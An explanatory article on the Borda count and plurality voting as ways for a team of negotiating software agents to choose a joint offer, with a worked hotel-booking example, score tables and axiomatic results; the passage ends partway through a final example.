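# The Borda count and plurality selection as rules for choosing a joint proposal in a team of AI agents

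## What does a team of agents decide when it makes one joint offer?

The Borda count and plurality selection are voting rules, which turn the preferences of several voters into one choice. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the options, each option earns points for its place in every ranking, and the option with the most points wins. Plurality selection chooses the option that the most voters name or accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began arguing in the eighteenth century about which candidate best represents a divided group, and the dispute is still open.

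Software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, sometimes have to make a single proposal as a group. *Analyzing Intra-Team Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues, 2011) studies agents that form a negotiation team, a group that bargains as one party because its members share a goal, though their preferences may conflict. Examples include a married couple buying a house and a farming cooperative. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) adds the talks on water resources between Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam, in which each country sent a team of specialists. The members of such a team need a way to choose which offer to make.

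### A week in Rome

The working example in this literature is a hotel booking. Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues (2016), in *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance*, describe a group of friends who want to spend a week in Rome and have to agree terms with a hotel. Each friend has an agent that has already elicited that friend's preferences, and the hotel has an agent too. Four issues are open:

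- the price per person, from 210 to 700 dollars for the week
- the cancellation fee per person, from 0 to 150 dollars
- the date of full payment, from the day of signing to the day of departure, 30 days later
- a discount at the hotel bar, from nothing to 20%

Each agent scores a complete offer X with a utility function, a formula whose result lies between 0 (worst) and 1 (best):

U_i(X) = w_i1 · V_i1(x_1) + … + w_in · V_in(x_n)

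Here x_j is the value of issue j in the offer, V_ij converts that value into a number between 0 and 1, and w_ij is agent i's weight for that issue. Each agent's weights add up to 1. The issues do not interact, so a low price is worth the same regardless of the bar discount.

The friends all want the same thing on each issue, such as a lower price, later payment and a larger bar discount, and the hotel wants the opposite. A change on one issue that helps one friend therefore never harms another. But the friends differ in how much weight they give each issue. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) gives one friend a weight of 0.5 on price and 0.35 on the bar discount, another 0.25 on each of the four issues, and the last 0.5 on the cancellation fee and 0.3 on price. These three would agree if the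 hotel gave way on all four issues. It will not, so they have to choose which concessions to ask for, and they rank those concessions differently.

Friends planning a real trip can also disagree on issues where nobody can predict which values a member will prefer. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) deals with such issues. The district of the city might be one, if one friend wants the centre and another a quiet suburb, so that no change of district suits both.

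A team could give all its utility functions to one central program and let it compute the best compromise. *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) raises three objections: agents may exaggerate their preferences to secure more for their owners, preferences are sensitive information, and combining many different utility functions is demanding. The review of team tasks cites a finding that about 90% of users of electronic applications care to some degree about how much information they give away. The worry about exaggeration is somewhat at odds with the 2011 paper, which assumes some truthfulness among teammates and considers widespread lying unlikely in teams that are cooperative by nature. Sending votes instead of utilities doesn't remove that worry, since an agent can also misreport a ranking.

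### One round of bargaining

The team works through a mediator, a trusted program that collects proposals and votes, announces the results and carries messages to and from the hotel. Members communicate with it anonymously, and the hotel's agent cannot tell that it is dealing with a team.

When the team votes on its offers, a round begins with a call for proposals. Each agent submits one candidate offer, and the mediator publishes the whole set to the team. The agents vote, and the mediator sends the winning offer to the hotel as the team's joint offer. The hotel accepts, withdraws or replies with a counter-offer, which the mediator puts to the team for a yes-or-no vote. If the team rejects the counter-offer, another round starts. This repeats until one side accepts or a deadline passes.

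How much an agent asks for depends on how late it is. Its aspiration level, s_i(t), is the utility that it demands in round t:

s_i(t) = 1 − (1 − RU_i)(t/T)^(1/β)

T is the team's deadline in rounds, which the members agreed on beforehand. RU_i is agent i's reservation utility, which is what the agent gets if the talks fail, so it rejects any offer worth less. β sets how fast the agent concedes. The agent demands the maximum of 1 at t = 0 and lowers its demand to RU_i by the deadline.

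With β = 1, an agent with a reservation utility of 0.2 concedes the same amount every round, so in round 10 of 20 it demands 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With β = 0.5, the formula squares the fraction t/T, and the agent demands 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. It concedes little early and most near the end, a pattern negotiation researchers call Boulware. With β = 2, the demand has already dropped to about 0.43, and the agent is called a conceder.

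Each agent proposes a candidate offer that is worth exactly s_i(t) to it. Many offers have that value, because a lower price can make up for a higher cancellation fee. The agent looks for one that is close to both the hotel's last offer and the team's last joint offer. It uses closeness because it cannot calculate the probability that the hotel will accept the offer or the probability that its teammates will vote for it.

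The table lists candidate offers, invented for illustration, for the three friends with the weights above, who all have an aspiration level of 0.6. The score for each issue rises linearly from the friends' worst value to their best.

| Candidate offer | Price (dollars) | Cancellation fee (dollars) | Days until payment | Bar discount | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 | Utility to agent 3 |
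|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from agent 1 | 308 | 150 | 15 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| B, from agent 2 | 455 | 75 | 30 | 8% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| C, from agent 3 | 602 | 0 | 6 | 4% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

An agent accepts a candidate offer if the offer is worth at least s_i(t) to that agent. In this set, each agent accepts only its own offer. If the mediator counts acceptances, the three offers tie and it has to draw one at random. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues point out this case.

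The draw could decide whether the friends get a deal in this round. The hotel's agent also lowers its demands by a formula of this kind, and it accepts a joint offer that is worth at least what it would demand in the next round. In the study that supplied the friends' weights, the hotel puts half of its weight on the cancellation fee. Offer A, which leaves the full fee in place, is then worth 0.72 to the hotel, against 0.39 for B and 0.40 for C. A hotel with the friends' deadline, reservation utility and β would demand 0.56 in round 11, so it would accept A and refuse B and C.

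### Four ways to run the team

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues compare four strategies for making the team's decisions, and they label each by the level of agreement that it guarantees:

- Representative (RE), "unilateral": one member bargains for everybody according to its own utility function.
- Similarity Simple Voting (SSV), "plurality/majority": the candidate offer that the most agents call acceptable goes out, and a majority is enough to accept an offer from the hotel.
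- Similarity Borda Voting (SBV), "semi-unanimity": the Borda count picks the joint offer, and the team accepts an offer from the hotel only if every member agrees.
- Full Unanimity Mediated (FUM), "unanimity": the mediator builds the joint offer issue by issue until it meets every member's aspiration level.

In 2011, SBV's full name was Similarity-Based Unanimity Borda Voting, and Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues listed it among the strategies in which the team decides unanimously. The later study keeps unanimity for accepting the hotel's offers, but says that for the team's own offers the degree of unanimity is "difficult to determine in our negotiation scenario".

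FUM has no such gap, but its guarantee assumes that all members want each issue to move in the same direction. If the friends disagree about the district, the mediator has no single direction to move it in. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues note that RE, SSV and SBV do not need this assumption. So a team has some reason to care what a Borda vote guarantees, even though a strategy with full unanimity exists.

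### Comparing offers two at a time

A ranking orders all the options from best to worst. In the example, agent 1 ranks the offers A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them B, A, C, and agent 3 ranks them C, B, A.

A majority comparison of two offers counts how many agents prefer each one to the other, ignoring all other offers. B beats A by two to one, since agents 2 and 3 prefer it, and B also beats C by two to one. This makes B the Condorcet winner, an offer that beats every other offer in these comparisons. C also loses to A by two to one, which makes it the Condorcet loser, an offer that loses to every other. The hotel would refuse B, but the comparisons don't reflect this because they count only the team's preferences.

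There may be no Condorcet winner. If the three rankings were A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by two to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the chance of such a cycle at 21.5% for seven voters and five candidates if every ranking is equally likely. Few real groups fit that assumption, and friends who all want a cheap room with a late payment date probably fit it worse than most. In teams with an even number of members, a comparison between two offers can also end in a tie.

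### Preferences and judgements

In the hotel case, the friends want different things and vote to find a compromise, so no joint offer is the correct one. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast this view of voting with another, in which some options really are better than others and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are. Voting then pools judgements, and one can ask how often the result is right.

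Language-model agents now do work of both kinds. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents each bargained for one employee, on both sides of a week-long office marketplace. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports a total of 186 transactions worth just over 4,000 dollars. Group travel is closer to the case of the friends in Rome. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 planning tasks in which a single agent has to draw out the private preferences of several simulated travellers and reconcile them. The travellers have at least one conflict in 77.4% of the tasks, but their preferences were generated for the benchmark, so the figure doesn't show how often real friends disagree. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) raises the possibility of agents that stand in for group members who cannot take part.

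Voting among language models is more often used to pool judgements. Several agents answer the same question, and the system returns the most frequent answer. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) names voting and debate as the usual ways to combine such agents. Papers in this area tend to say "majority voting" even where an answer can win without a majority, so the method is a form of first-choice plurality.

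The justification for plurality selection goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time. *Debate or Vote* (2025) extends the argument to questions with many possible answers, where agents need only be somewhat more likely to choose the correct answer than any other. Independence is the weak point, since agents with shared pretraining can make the same mistakes, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) stresses.

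The same rule can serve either purpose. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every rule that awards points by rank, including the Borda count and first-choice plurality, picks the option most likely to be best under some model of independent errors. In one such model for the Borda count, a voter is twice as likely to rank the truly best option first as second, twice as likely to rank it second as third, and so on. But evidence about one purpose does not carry over to the other, so a high score on questions with known answers does not mean that a rule will treat the friend who dreads cancellation fees decently.

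Some decisions mix the two. Whether the hotel will accept offer A is a question with a right answer, and the friends' agents could in principle pool their estimates of it, but they never do so in the hotel protocol. Each agent makes its own guess about the hotel when it chooses what to propose, then votes using only its own utility function.

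## How does the Borda count turn rankings into one offer?

In Similarity Borda Voting (SBV), each agent's vote is a ranking of all the published offers. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues run the vote as follows:

1. The mediator publishes the m candidate offers to the team.
2. Each agent calculates what every offer is worth to it and sorts the offers from worst to best.
3. The agent gives each offer its position in that order minus one, so the worst offer gets 0 points and the best gets m − 1.
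4. The mediator adds up the points. An offer's total is its Borda score.
5. The offer with the highest score becomes the joint offer. If several offers share the highest score, the mediator picks one of them at random.

If p_i(X) stands for the points that agent i gives to offer X, the Borda score is

B(X) = p_1(X) + p_2(X) + … + p_n(X)

In the Rome example, agent 1 values offers A, B and C at 0.60, 0.49 and 0.28, so it gives them 2, 1 and 0 points. Only the order matters, so B would still get 1 point if it were worth 0.59 or 0.29. Agent 2 gives B 2 points and A 1. Agent 3 gives C 2 points and B 1. B therefore wins with 4 points, against 3 for A and 2 for C.

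The Borda count breaks the tie in acceptances, but it picks an offer the hotel would refuse. A random draw would have given the friends a one-in-three chance of a deal in this round.

### Five agents and four offers

A slightly larger team shows how an offer can win with little first-place support. The rankings here are made up.

| Agent | Ranking, best first | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Points for D |
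|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A D B C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | A D C B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | B D C A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | C D B A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | D B C A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Borda score** | | **6** | **7** | **6** | **11** |

D wins easily, although only agent 5 ranks it first (first-choice plurality would pick A). The other four agents all put D second.

An offer that every agent ranked first would score n(m − 1), which is 15 here. Dividing an offer's Borda score by this maximum gives its normalised Borda score, which can be compared across teams of different sizes. D's normalised score is 11/15, or about 0.73.

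### What the score counts

Each agent gives an offer one point for every rival the agent ranks below it. With four offers, first place is therefore worth 3 points and last place is worth 0. An offer's total across all agents is the number of times an agent prefers it to a rival. Five agents each compare D with three rivals, and D wins 11 of these 15 comparisons. An offer's normalised Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

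The same wins can be grouped by rival instead of by agent:

| Offer | Agents who prefer it to A | … to B | … to C | … to D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 2 | – | 1 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | – | 11 |

So a mediator could get the same scores by holding a separate vote on each pair of offers and adding up the votes for each offer.

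This way of counting also shows that the average score doesn't depend on the rankings. With m offers there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each agent gives one point per pair, to the offer it prefers. The n agents therefore give n × m(m − 1)/2 points in total, an average of n(m − 1)/2 per offer. The highest score can't be below the average, so a Borda winner has a normalised score of at least one half, and exactly one half only when all the offers tie. In the example the average is 7.5, and D is the only offer above it.

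*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) expresses this through majority margins. An offer's margin over a rival is the number of agents who prefer the offer minus the number who prefer the rival. The sum of an offer's margins equals twice its Borda score minus n(m − 1). D's margins of 1, 3 and 3 add up to 7, which equals 2 × 11 − 15. An offer with an above-average score therefore has a positive total margin. It may still lose to some rivals, because a large margin over one can outweigh a small defeat by another.

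### Ties, copies and incomplete rankings

The procedure so far assumes that one offer has the highest score, that all offers are distinct, and that every agent ranks all of them without ties. If any of these assumptions fails, the team needs an additional rule, and which rule it chooses can change the joint offer.

Two candidates can tie for the highest Borda score. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, give an example in which five voters rank five candidates as w y z x v, x w z v y, y v x w z, x z y w v and w y x z v. Candidates x and w both score 13, and y scores 12. SBV's mediator would choose between x and w at random. A team that settled ties by a majority comparison would always choose x, because three of the five voters prefer it to w.

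Two agents can also submit the same offer. SBV's mediator collects the proposals in a set, so it lists identical offers once. In the example with offers A to D, agents 1 and 2 might both have proposed A. Suppose the mediator listed both copies and each agent split the points for the copies' two places evenly. B, C and D would each gain 3 points, one from each agent that prefers them to A, and each copy of A would gain 2.5. D would still win, by 14 points to 10 for B. In a closer vote the copy could change the result, because it could give a rival two points more than it gives an offer that leads by one.

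SBV's definition gives every offer its own position in an agent's ranking but doesn't say how to order two offers that the agent values equally. If the agent follows the order of the mediator's list, the offer listed first gets an undeserved point.

The alternative is to let agents report ties. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) compares several ways to score such a vote, using a voter who ties a and b for first, puts c and d in a tie below them, and ranks e last. In its example, if tied candidates get the points for the lowest place they occupy, the scores are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) instead uses the average of the points for the tied places, which gives 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. A third method counts the groups below a candidate rather than the candidates, which gives 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. *Consistency, unanimity,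 and the Borda rule in social ranking* (2026) favours this third method, but for a different problem, ranking individuals by the coalitions they belong to.

Averaging is better for a team because the agent's points still total 10, as in a strict ranking of five offers. The other two methods give totals of 8 and 6, so an undecided agent has less influence. Averaging also preserves the result about the average score, with a tied comparison counting as half a win. Under the other two methods, a team of completely indifferent agents would give every offer 0 points.

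Every ranking in SBV is complete, because each agent can calculate a utility for every offer on the list. Where voters may name only their favourites, rankings can be incomplete, and *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) describes three ways to count them. The untreated count gives the named offers their usual points and the rest nothing. The modified count gives 1 point to the lowest offer named, 2 to the next one up, and so on, so the offers in a full ranking of four get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The averaged count gives the named offers their usual points and divides the remaining points equally among the others.

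These conventions can produce three different results from the same votes. Suppose agents 1 and 2 submit their full rankings, while agents 3, 4 and 5 name only B, C and D respectively:

| Count | Points from an agent that names one offer | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3 to that offer, 0 to the others | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 | D wins |
| Modified | 1 to that offer, 0 to the others | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 | A wins |
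| Averaged | 3 to that offer, 1 to each of the others | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | A and D tie |

The modified count encourages agents to rank every proposal by giving less weight to agents that don't. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* favors the averaged count because of this unequal weighting. A team has to choose which count to use before it votes.

### What the mediator learns

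The mediator learns each agent's complete ranking from the points the agent gives the offers. It doesn't learn the agent's utilities, issue weights, aspiration level or reservation utility, or which offers the agent would accept. An agent that dislikes every offer can submit the same ranking as one that would be happy with any of them. An acceptance vote shows which offers an agent would accept, but not how it ranks the offers it accepts or those it rejects.

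A ranking still reveals some information about how an agent weighs the issues. In the Rome example, offer A is better for the friends than B on price and bar discount, and worse on the cancellation fee and payment date. A mediator that knew how the friends score each issue could work out that any agent preferring A to B gives the fee and the payment date less than 37.5% of its total weight. Agent 1 actually gives them 15%. More comparisons would narrow the range, especially if the mediator could match rankings from the same agent across successive rounds. Anonymous messages are meant to make such matching harder.

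Teammates learn less than the mediator, since they don't need to see one another's votes.

### Borda's argument for even steps

Nicholas of Cusa proposed a rule of this kind in 1435. The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval officer, whose memoir appeared in the French Royal Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781. *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (De Grazia, 1953) translates the memoir into English.

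Borda argued that the points should rise in equal steps. If a voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, nothing on the ballot suggests that the voter places B nearer to A than to C, so the step from C to B should count as much as the step from B to A. He gave last place 1 point rather than 0, which adds the same amount to every score and changes no result. He also proved that a candidate's score matches the votes the candidate would collect in separate contests against each rival.

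One of Borda's examples has 21 voters. One voter ranks the candidates A B C, seven rank them A C B, seven B C A and six C B A. On Borda's scale, C gets 47 points, B 42 and A 37, the reverse of their order by first-place votes.

The Academy used Borda's principles for a time to elect its officers. He thought the method applied just as well to private bodies that choose among proposals, which is close to what a negotiation team does.

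His argument for equal steps is weak, though, because a ballot that doesn't show the size of the steps gives no reason to think they are equal. De Grazia treats the equality as a postulate. Later authors have tried to justify the rule by its behaviour instead.

### What singles the rule out

An axiomatic result lists some conditions on a voting rule and proves that only one rule, or one family of rules, meets them all. Peyton Young published the best-known result for the Borda count in 1974. It has four conditions, which Goto and Nakada restate for complete rankings of the options:

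- **Neutrality:** the names of the options make no difference.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups each place X above Y, the two groups combined also place X above Y.
- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one voter, the result is that voter's ranking.
- **Cancellation:** if every majority comparison is a tie, all the options tie.

Maskin (2024) notes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that consistency, together with equal treatment of voters and of options, leaves only rules that award points by rank. First-choice plurality is one of these rules, with 1 point for first place and 0 for every other, but cancellation excludes it. Suppose one agent ranks three offers A B C and another ranks them C B A. Every majority comparison is tied at one to one, so cancellation requires the three offers to tie. The Borda count gives each offer 2 points. Plurality gives A and C one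 vote each and B none, so it ranks B last even though no majority prefers another offer to B.

Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, prove a related result that also covers voters who report ties. Their rule selects every option with an above-average Borda score, which in the five-agent example is only D. A Condorcet loser, an option with a negative margin against every rival, always scores below average. Diss and Tlidi (2016), in *Another perspective on Borda's paradox*, report that in large enough electorates the Borda count is the only rule awarding points by rank that can never elect a Condorcet loser.

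Maskin starts from Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders those two. The Borda count fails this condition. Suppose 45% of voters rank the options x, z, y from best to worst, and 55% rank them y, x, z. Then x beats y by 35 points per hundred voters. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y beats x by 10 points, although no voter has changed their order of x and y.

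Maskin considers this reasonable because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a larger difference between x and y than a voter who places them side by side. His weaker condition therefore lets the result depend on which of the two each voter prefers and how many options the voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that meets both this condition and several milder ones that most common voting rules meet.

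His proof assumes a continuum of voters, so it does not directly apply to a team of five. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by also requiring that small changes in preferences don't affect the outcome too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) uses weaker assumptions. It shows that with at least four options, only three rules satisfy Maskin's weaker condition and treat all voters and all options equally: the Borda count, the Borda count upside down, and a rule that always declares a tie. With three options, other rules also meet these conditions.

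Barberà and Bossert show how the Borda count's ranking of two options depends on the other options. To compare x with y, the Borda count takes the number of voters who prefer x and adds the number of options each of them places between the two. It does the same for y, and the option with the larger sum ranks higher. In their five-voter example, three voters prefer y to x and two prefer x to y. The two who prefer x place a total of four options in between, while the three who prefer y place a total of two. The sums are 6 for x and 5 for y, so x finishes ahead although a majority prefers y.

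Whether that is a merit depends on what the team wants from a vote. The economist Duncan Black proposed choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one and using the Borda count otherwise. Goto and Nakada study rules that keep the Borda scores but eliminate low-scoring options and recount. Some of these rules always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, but Goto and Nakada prove that no rule in their class fully satisfies Young's consistency condition.

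## Why can a plurality winner be bad for most of the team, and what does Borda change?

In the example with five agents and offers A to D, A wins under plurality with two of the five first-choice votes, although the other three agents all rank it last. A therefore loses to each of B, C and D by three to two in a head-to-head vote, which makes it the Condorcet loser.

SSV, the negotiating teams' voting strategy, would also pick A if each agent accepted only its favourite. But SSV counts acceptances rather than first places, so it can pick a different winner from plurality.

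### Two meanings of plurality

SSV chooses a joint offer by counting acceptances. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues call this a plurality rule, but it is closer to approval voting, in which voters can approve as many options as they like, than to first-choice plurality, in which each agent has one vote.

An SSV agent cannot choose how many offers to approve. Its own proposal is worth exactly its aspiration level, so it accepts that proposal and every offer it likes at least as well. The version that Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues built for the negotiation simulator GENIUS uses this comparison directly as its rule, so an agent accepts a teammate's offer if it values that offer at least as much as its own proposal in that round.

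The acceptance count therefore depends on who proposed what, even when the rankings stay the same. Here are two ways in which the same four offers could have reached the mediator:

| Agent | Ranking, best first | Case 1: proposes | Accepts | Case 2: proposes | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A D B C | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A D C B | A | A | D | A, D |
| 3 | B D C A | B | B | C | B, D, C |
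| 4 | C D B A | C | C | B | C, D, B |
| 5 | D B C A | D | D | D | D |

In case 1, every agent likes its own proposal best and accepts nothing else. A wins with two acceptances, as under first-choice plurality. In case 2, three agents prefer some teammate's offer to their own. D now has four acceptances and the others have two each, so SSV sends D. First-choice plurality still picks A, while the Borda count picks D in both cases.

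So a criticism of first-choice plurality applies to SSV only to the extent that agents accept few proposals other than their own. The rest of this comparison uses first-choice plurality unless it mentions acceptances.

### How two agents outvote three

A wins because the three agents that dislike it have three different favourites. Voting theorists call this vote splitting. If B, C or D were the only alternative to A, all three agents would vote for it and A would lose. If the team dropped only B, agent 3 would vote for D instead, and D would tie with A at two votes each.

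Plurality also ignores everything below first place. Four agents put D second and none puts it last, but a ballot with one name on it doesn't show this, or that agents 3, 4 and 5 agree about A. The mediator sees only one vote each for B, C and D from those three, so it could not tell this team from one in which they all put A second.

Borda complained about the same pattern in his example with 21 voters, where A had the most first places only because the 13 voters who opposed it split between B and C. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, quote his comparison of B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

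Votes split easily under the negotiation protocol because the voters also supply the options. Three friends who all care mostly about price will submit three slightly different cheap offers, and each may like their own best. A party in a public election can avoid the problem by agreeing on one candidate, but the agents in a negotiation team can't agree on one offer beforehand because they send their proposals to the mediator anonymously and don't talk to one another.

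### A plurality is not a majority

When the Borda count replaces offer A with D, it gives the majority more influence. The two agents who get their way with A are a minority. The majority suffers under A and would defeat it in a comparison with any other offer. The negotiation-team papers instead describe the Borda count as a remedy for majority power. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues write that it selects broadly accepted options instead of "the majority/plurality option", and give avoiding the tyranny of the majority as an example. Their 2011 paper calls SSV's selection rule a majority rule.

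Tyranny of the majority is a different problem, in which a majority gets its way however bad the outcome is for everyone else. SSV allows this when the team answers the hotel, because more than half of the agents can accept a counter-offer that the others find unacceptable. In a team of five, three friends could commit the other two to a cancellation fee they reject. SBV prevents this with a unanimity vote, which is independent of the Borda count.

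Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, quote an earlier distinction between majority-decisive rules and majority tyranny. A rule is majority-decisive if any majority that agrees on a favourite can impose it. Tyranny also requires a permanent majority group and unjust choices. If a different majority forms on each question, everyone wins sometimes. A negotiation team is closer to having a permanent majority, since its members keep the same weights from the first round to the last. If three of five friends have nearly the same priorities, they will tend to vote together in every round.

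The Borda count can therefore stop a minority from winning when the majority splits its vote, which few people would object to, but it can also stop a united majority from winning.

### Why a Condorcet loser cannot win a Borda vote

An offer's Borda score is the number of times that an agent prefers it to a rival. Suppose the offer L is a Condorcet loser in a team of n agents with m offers. Then:

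1. L loses to each of its m − 1 rivals, so fewer than n/2 agents prefer L to any given rival.
2. Adding over the rivals, L's Borda score is less than (m − 1) × n/2.
3. The average Borda score is exactly n(m − 1)/2.
4. L is therefore below the average, some other offer is above it, and L cannot have the highest score.

Offer A gets 2 points from each of its three comparisons, for a total of 6. This is below the average of 7.5, no matter how the other agents rank B, C and D. The proof also covers an offer that ties some comparisons, as long as it loses at least one and wins none.

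*Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules and the Strict Condorcet* (2025) also uses the average score to rule out such a winner. In its example, plurality elects a Condorcet loser that has the lowest Borda score of the four options (11), while the Condorcet winner has the highest (14).

A Condorcet winner may not finish first in a Borda vote, but the same argument in reverse shows that it must score above average and so can't finish last. Diss and Tlidi trace this result to Daunou in 1803.

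The Borda count's uniqueness in this respect, which holds in large enough electorates, is a result of Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976), in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*. Rules that come close to Borda's even steps fail less often, but they do fail. With three options, a rule can give 1 point for first place, 0 for last and some value in between for second. Doi and Nakamura cite calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for 101 voters, which give the probability that such a rule elects a Condorcet loser when one exists:

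| Points for second place | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5% |

A rule closer to Borda is better only on average. Doi and Nakamura prove that, for any two different rules of this kind other than Borda, each elects a Condorcet loser for some sets of rankings where the other doesn't. So a rule that gives 0.499 points for second place can elect a Condorcet loser when plurality would not.

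### Does it matter in a small team?

We can infer little about a team of five from the Borda count being the only safe rule in large electorates. Okamoto and Sakai (2019), in *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited*, show that for any fixed number of voters, the Borda count is not the only safe rule. With three options and six voters, every rule that awards points by place passes their test.

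Plurality can choose a Condorcet loser outright only if the team has at least five agents. Fewer than half of the agents put such a loser first, and every rival has fewer first places still. In a team of five, the loser must have two first places and each rival at most one, so the other three agents must have three different favourites, which requires at least four offers. With only three offers, it takes seven agents, split three, two and two. The example with offers A to D is therefore the smallest possible case, and a team of five in which everyone submits a different offer is large enough for it.

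Ties make it easier for plurality to select a Condorcet loser. If six agents give three offers two first places each, and the four who don't put A first all put it last, A is a Condorcet loser with a one-in-three chance of winning a random draw. Okamoto and Sakai's result for six voters can therefore hold only for outright wins. The three friends in Rome face the same risk under SSV, since the mediator's random draw may pick C, their Condorcet loser. The Borda count can't select a Condorcet loser even in a tie, because a Condorcet loser's score is always below the highest.

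### How many agents can rank the winner last?

An offer can be a Condorcet loser, meaning that it loses every pairwise comparison, even if no agent ranks it last, and many agents can rank an offer last without it being a Condorcet loser. For a team that wants to avoid a bad result for most of its members, the number of agents who rank an offer last is a more direct measure than whether it is a Condorcet loser.

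With n agents and m offers, a plurality winner must have at least n/m first places, because that is the average per offer. All the other agents may put it last, so it can be the last choice of up to (m − 1)/m of the team. That is two thirds of the team with three offers, three quarters with four, and 90% with ten. The share reaches this limit only if all the offers tie on first places, so it is always lower for an outright winner.

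A Borda winner must have at least an average score, n(m − 1)/2. If L agents put it last, they give it nothing, and the others can give it at most m − 1 points each. So

(n − L)(m − 1) ≥ n(m − 1)/2, which means L ≤ n/2.

At most half of the team can rank a Borda winner last, however many offers there are. If exactly half do, the winner's score equals the average, so every offer ties. In a team of five choosing among four offers, at most two agents can rank the Borda winner last, but up to three can rank an outright plurality winner last.

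A team could go further and count only last places, sending the offer with the fewest. This is the inverse plurality rule, which gives 1 point for every place except last. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) shows that, with m options, any group larger than 1/m of the voters can then block an option that all its members rank last. With five offers, two agents out of five are enough. But votes against offers can also be split. If the group dislikes two offers and its members disagree about which is worse, their last places are divided between the two, and no group short of the whole electorate is sure to block both.

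Under both plurality and the Borda count, the winner can lose a two-way comparison with another offer by a majority of up to (m − 1)/m of the agents, which is worse than the Borda bound on last places might suggest. A plurality winner might have only n/m first places, while all the other agents prefer the same rival. A Borda winner can lose by as much if the agents who prefer the rival rank it just above the winner, while the few who prefer the winner rank the winner first and the rival last.

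Such large defeats are rare, at least in one simple model. In *The q-Condorcet efficiency of positional rules*, Courtin, Martin and Moyouwou (2013) assume three candidates and a very large electorate, with every division of voters among the six possible rankings equally likely. A majority prefers some other candidate to the plurality winner in 17% of cases, and to the Borda winner in 14%. Both figures include cycles, in which any winner would lose to another candidate. At least 60% of voters prefer the same other candidate to the plurality winner in 1.2% of cases, and to the Borda winner in 0.5%. That share never exceeds two thirds under either rule. Borda is slightly better than plurality on this measure.

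### When a majority loses a Borda vote

The Borda count's protection against unpopular winners has a price. Suppose a team of five has three offers:

| Number of agents | Ranking, best first | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X Y Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Y Z X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Borda score** | | **6** | **7** | **2** |

Three of the five agents put X first. X beats both Y and Z by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and no vote was split. Plurality picks X, but the Borda count picks Y by 7 points to 6.

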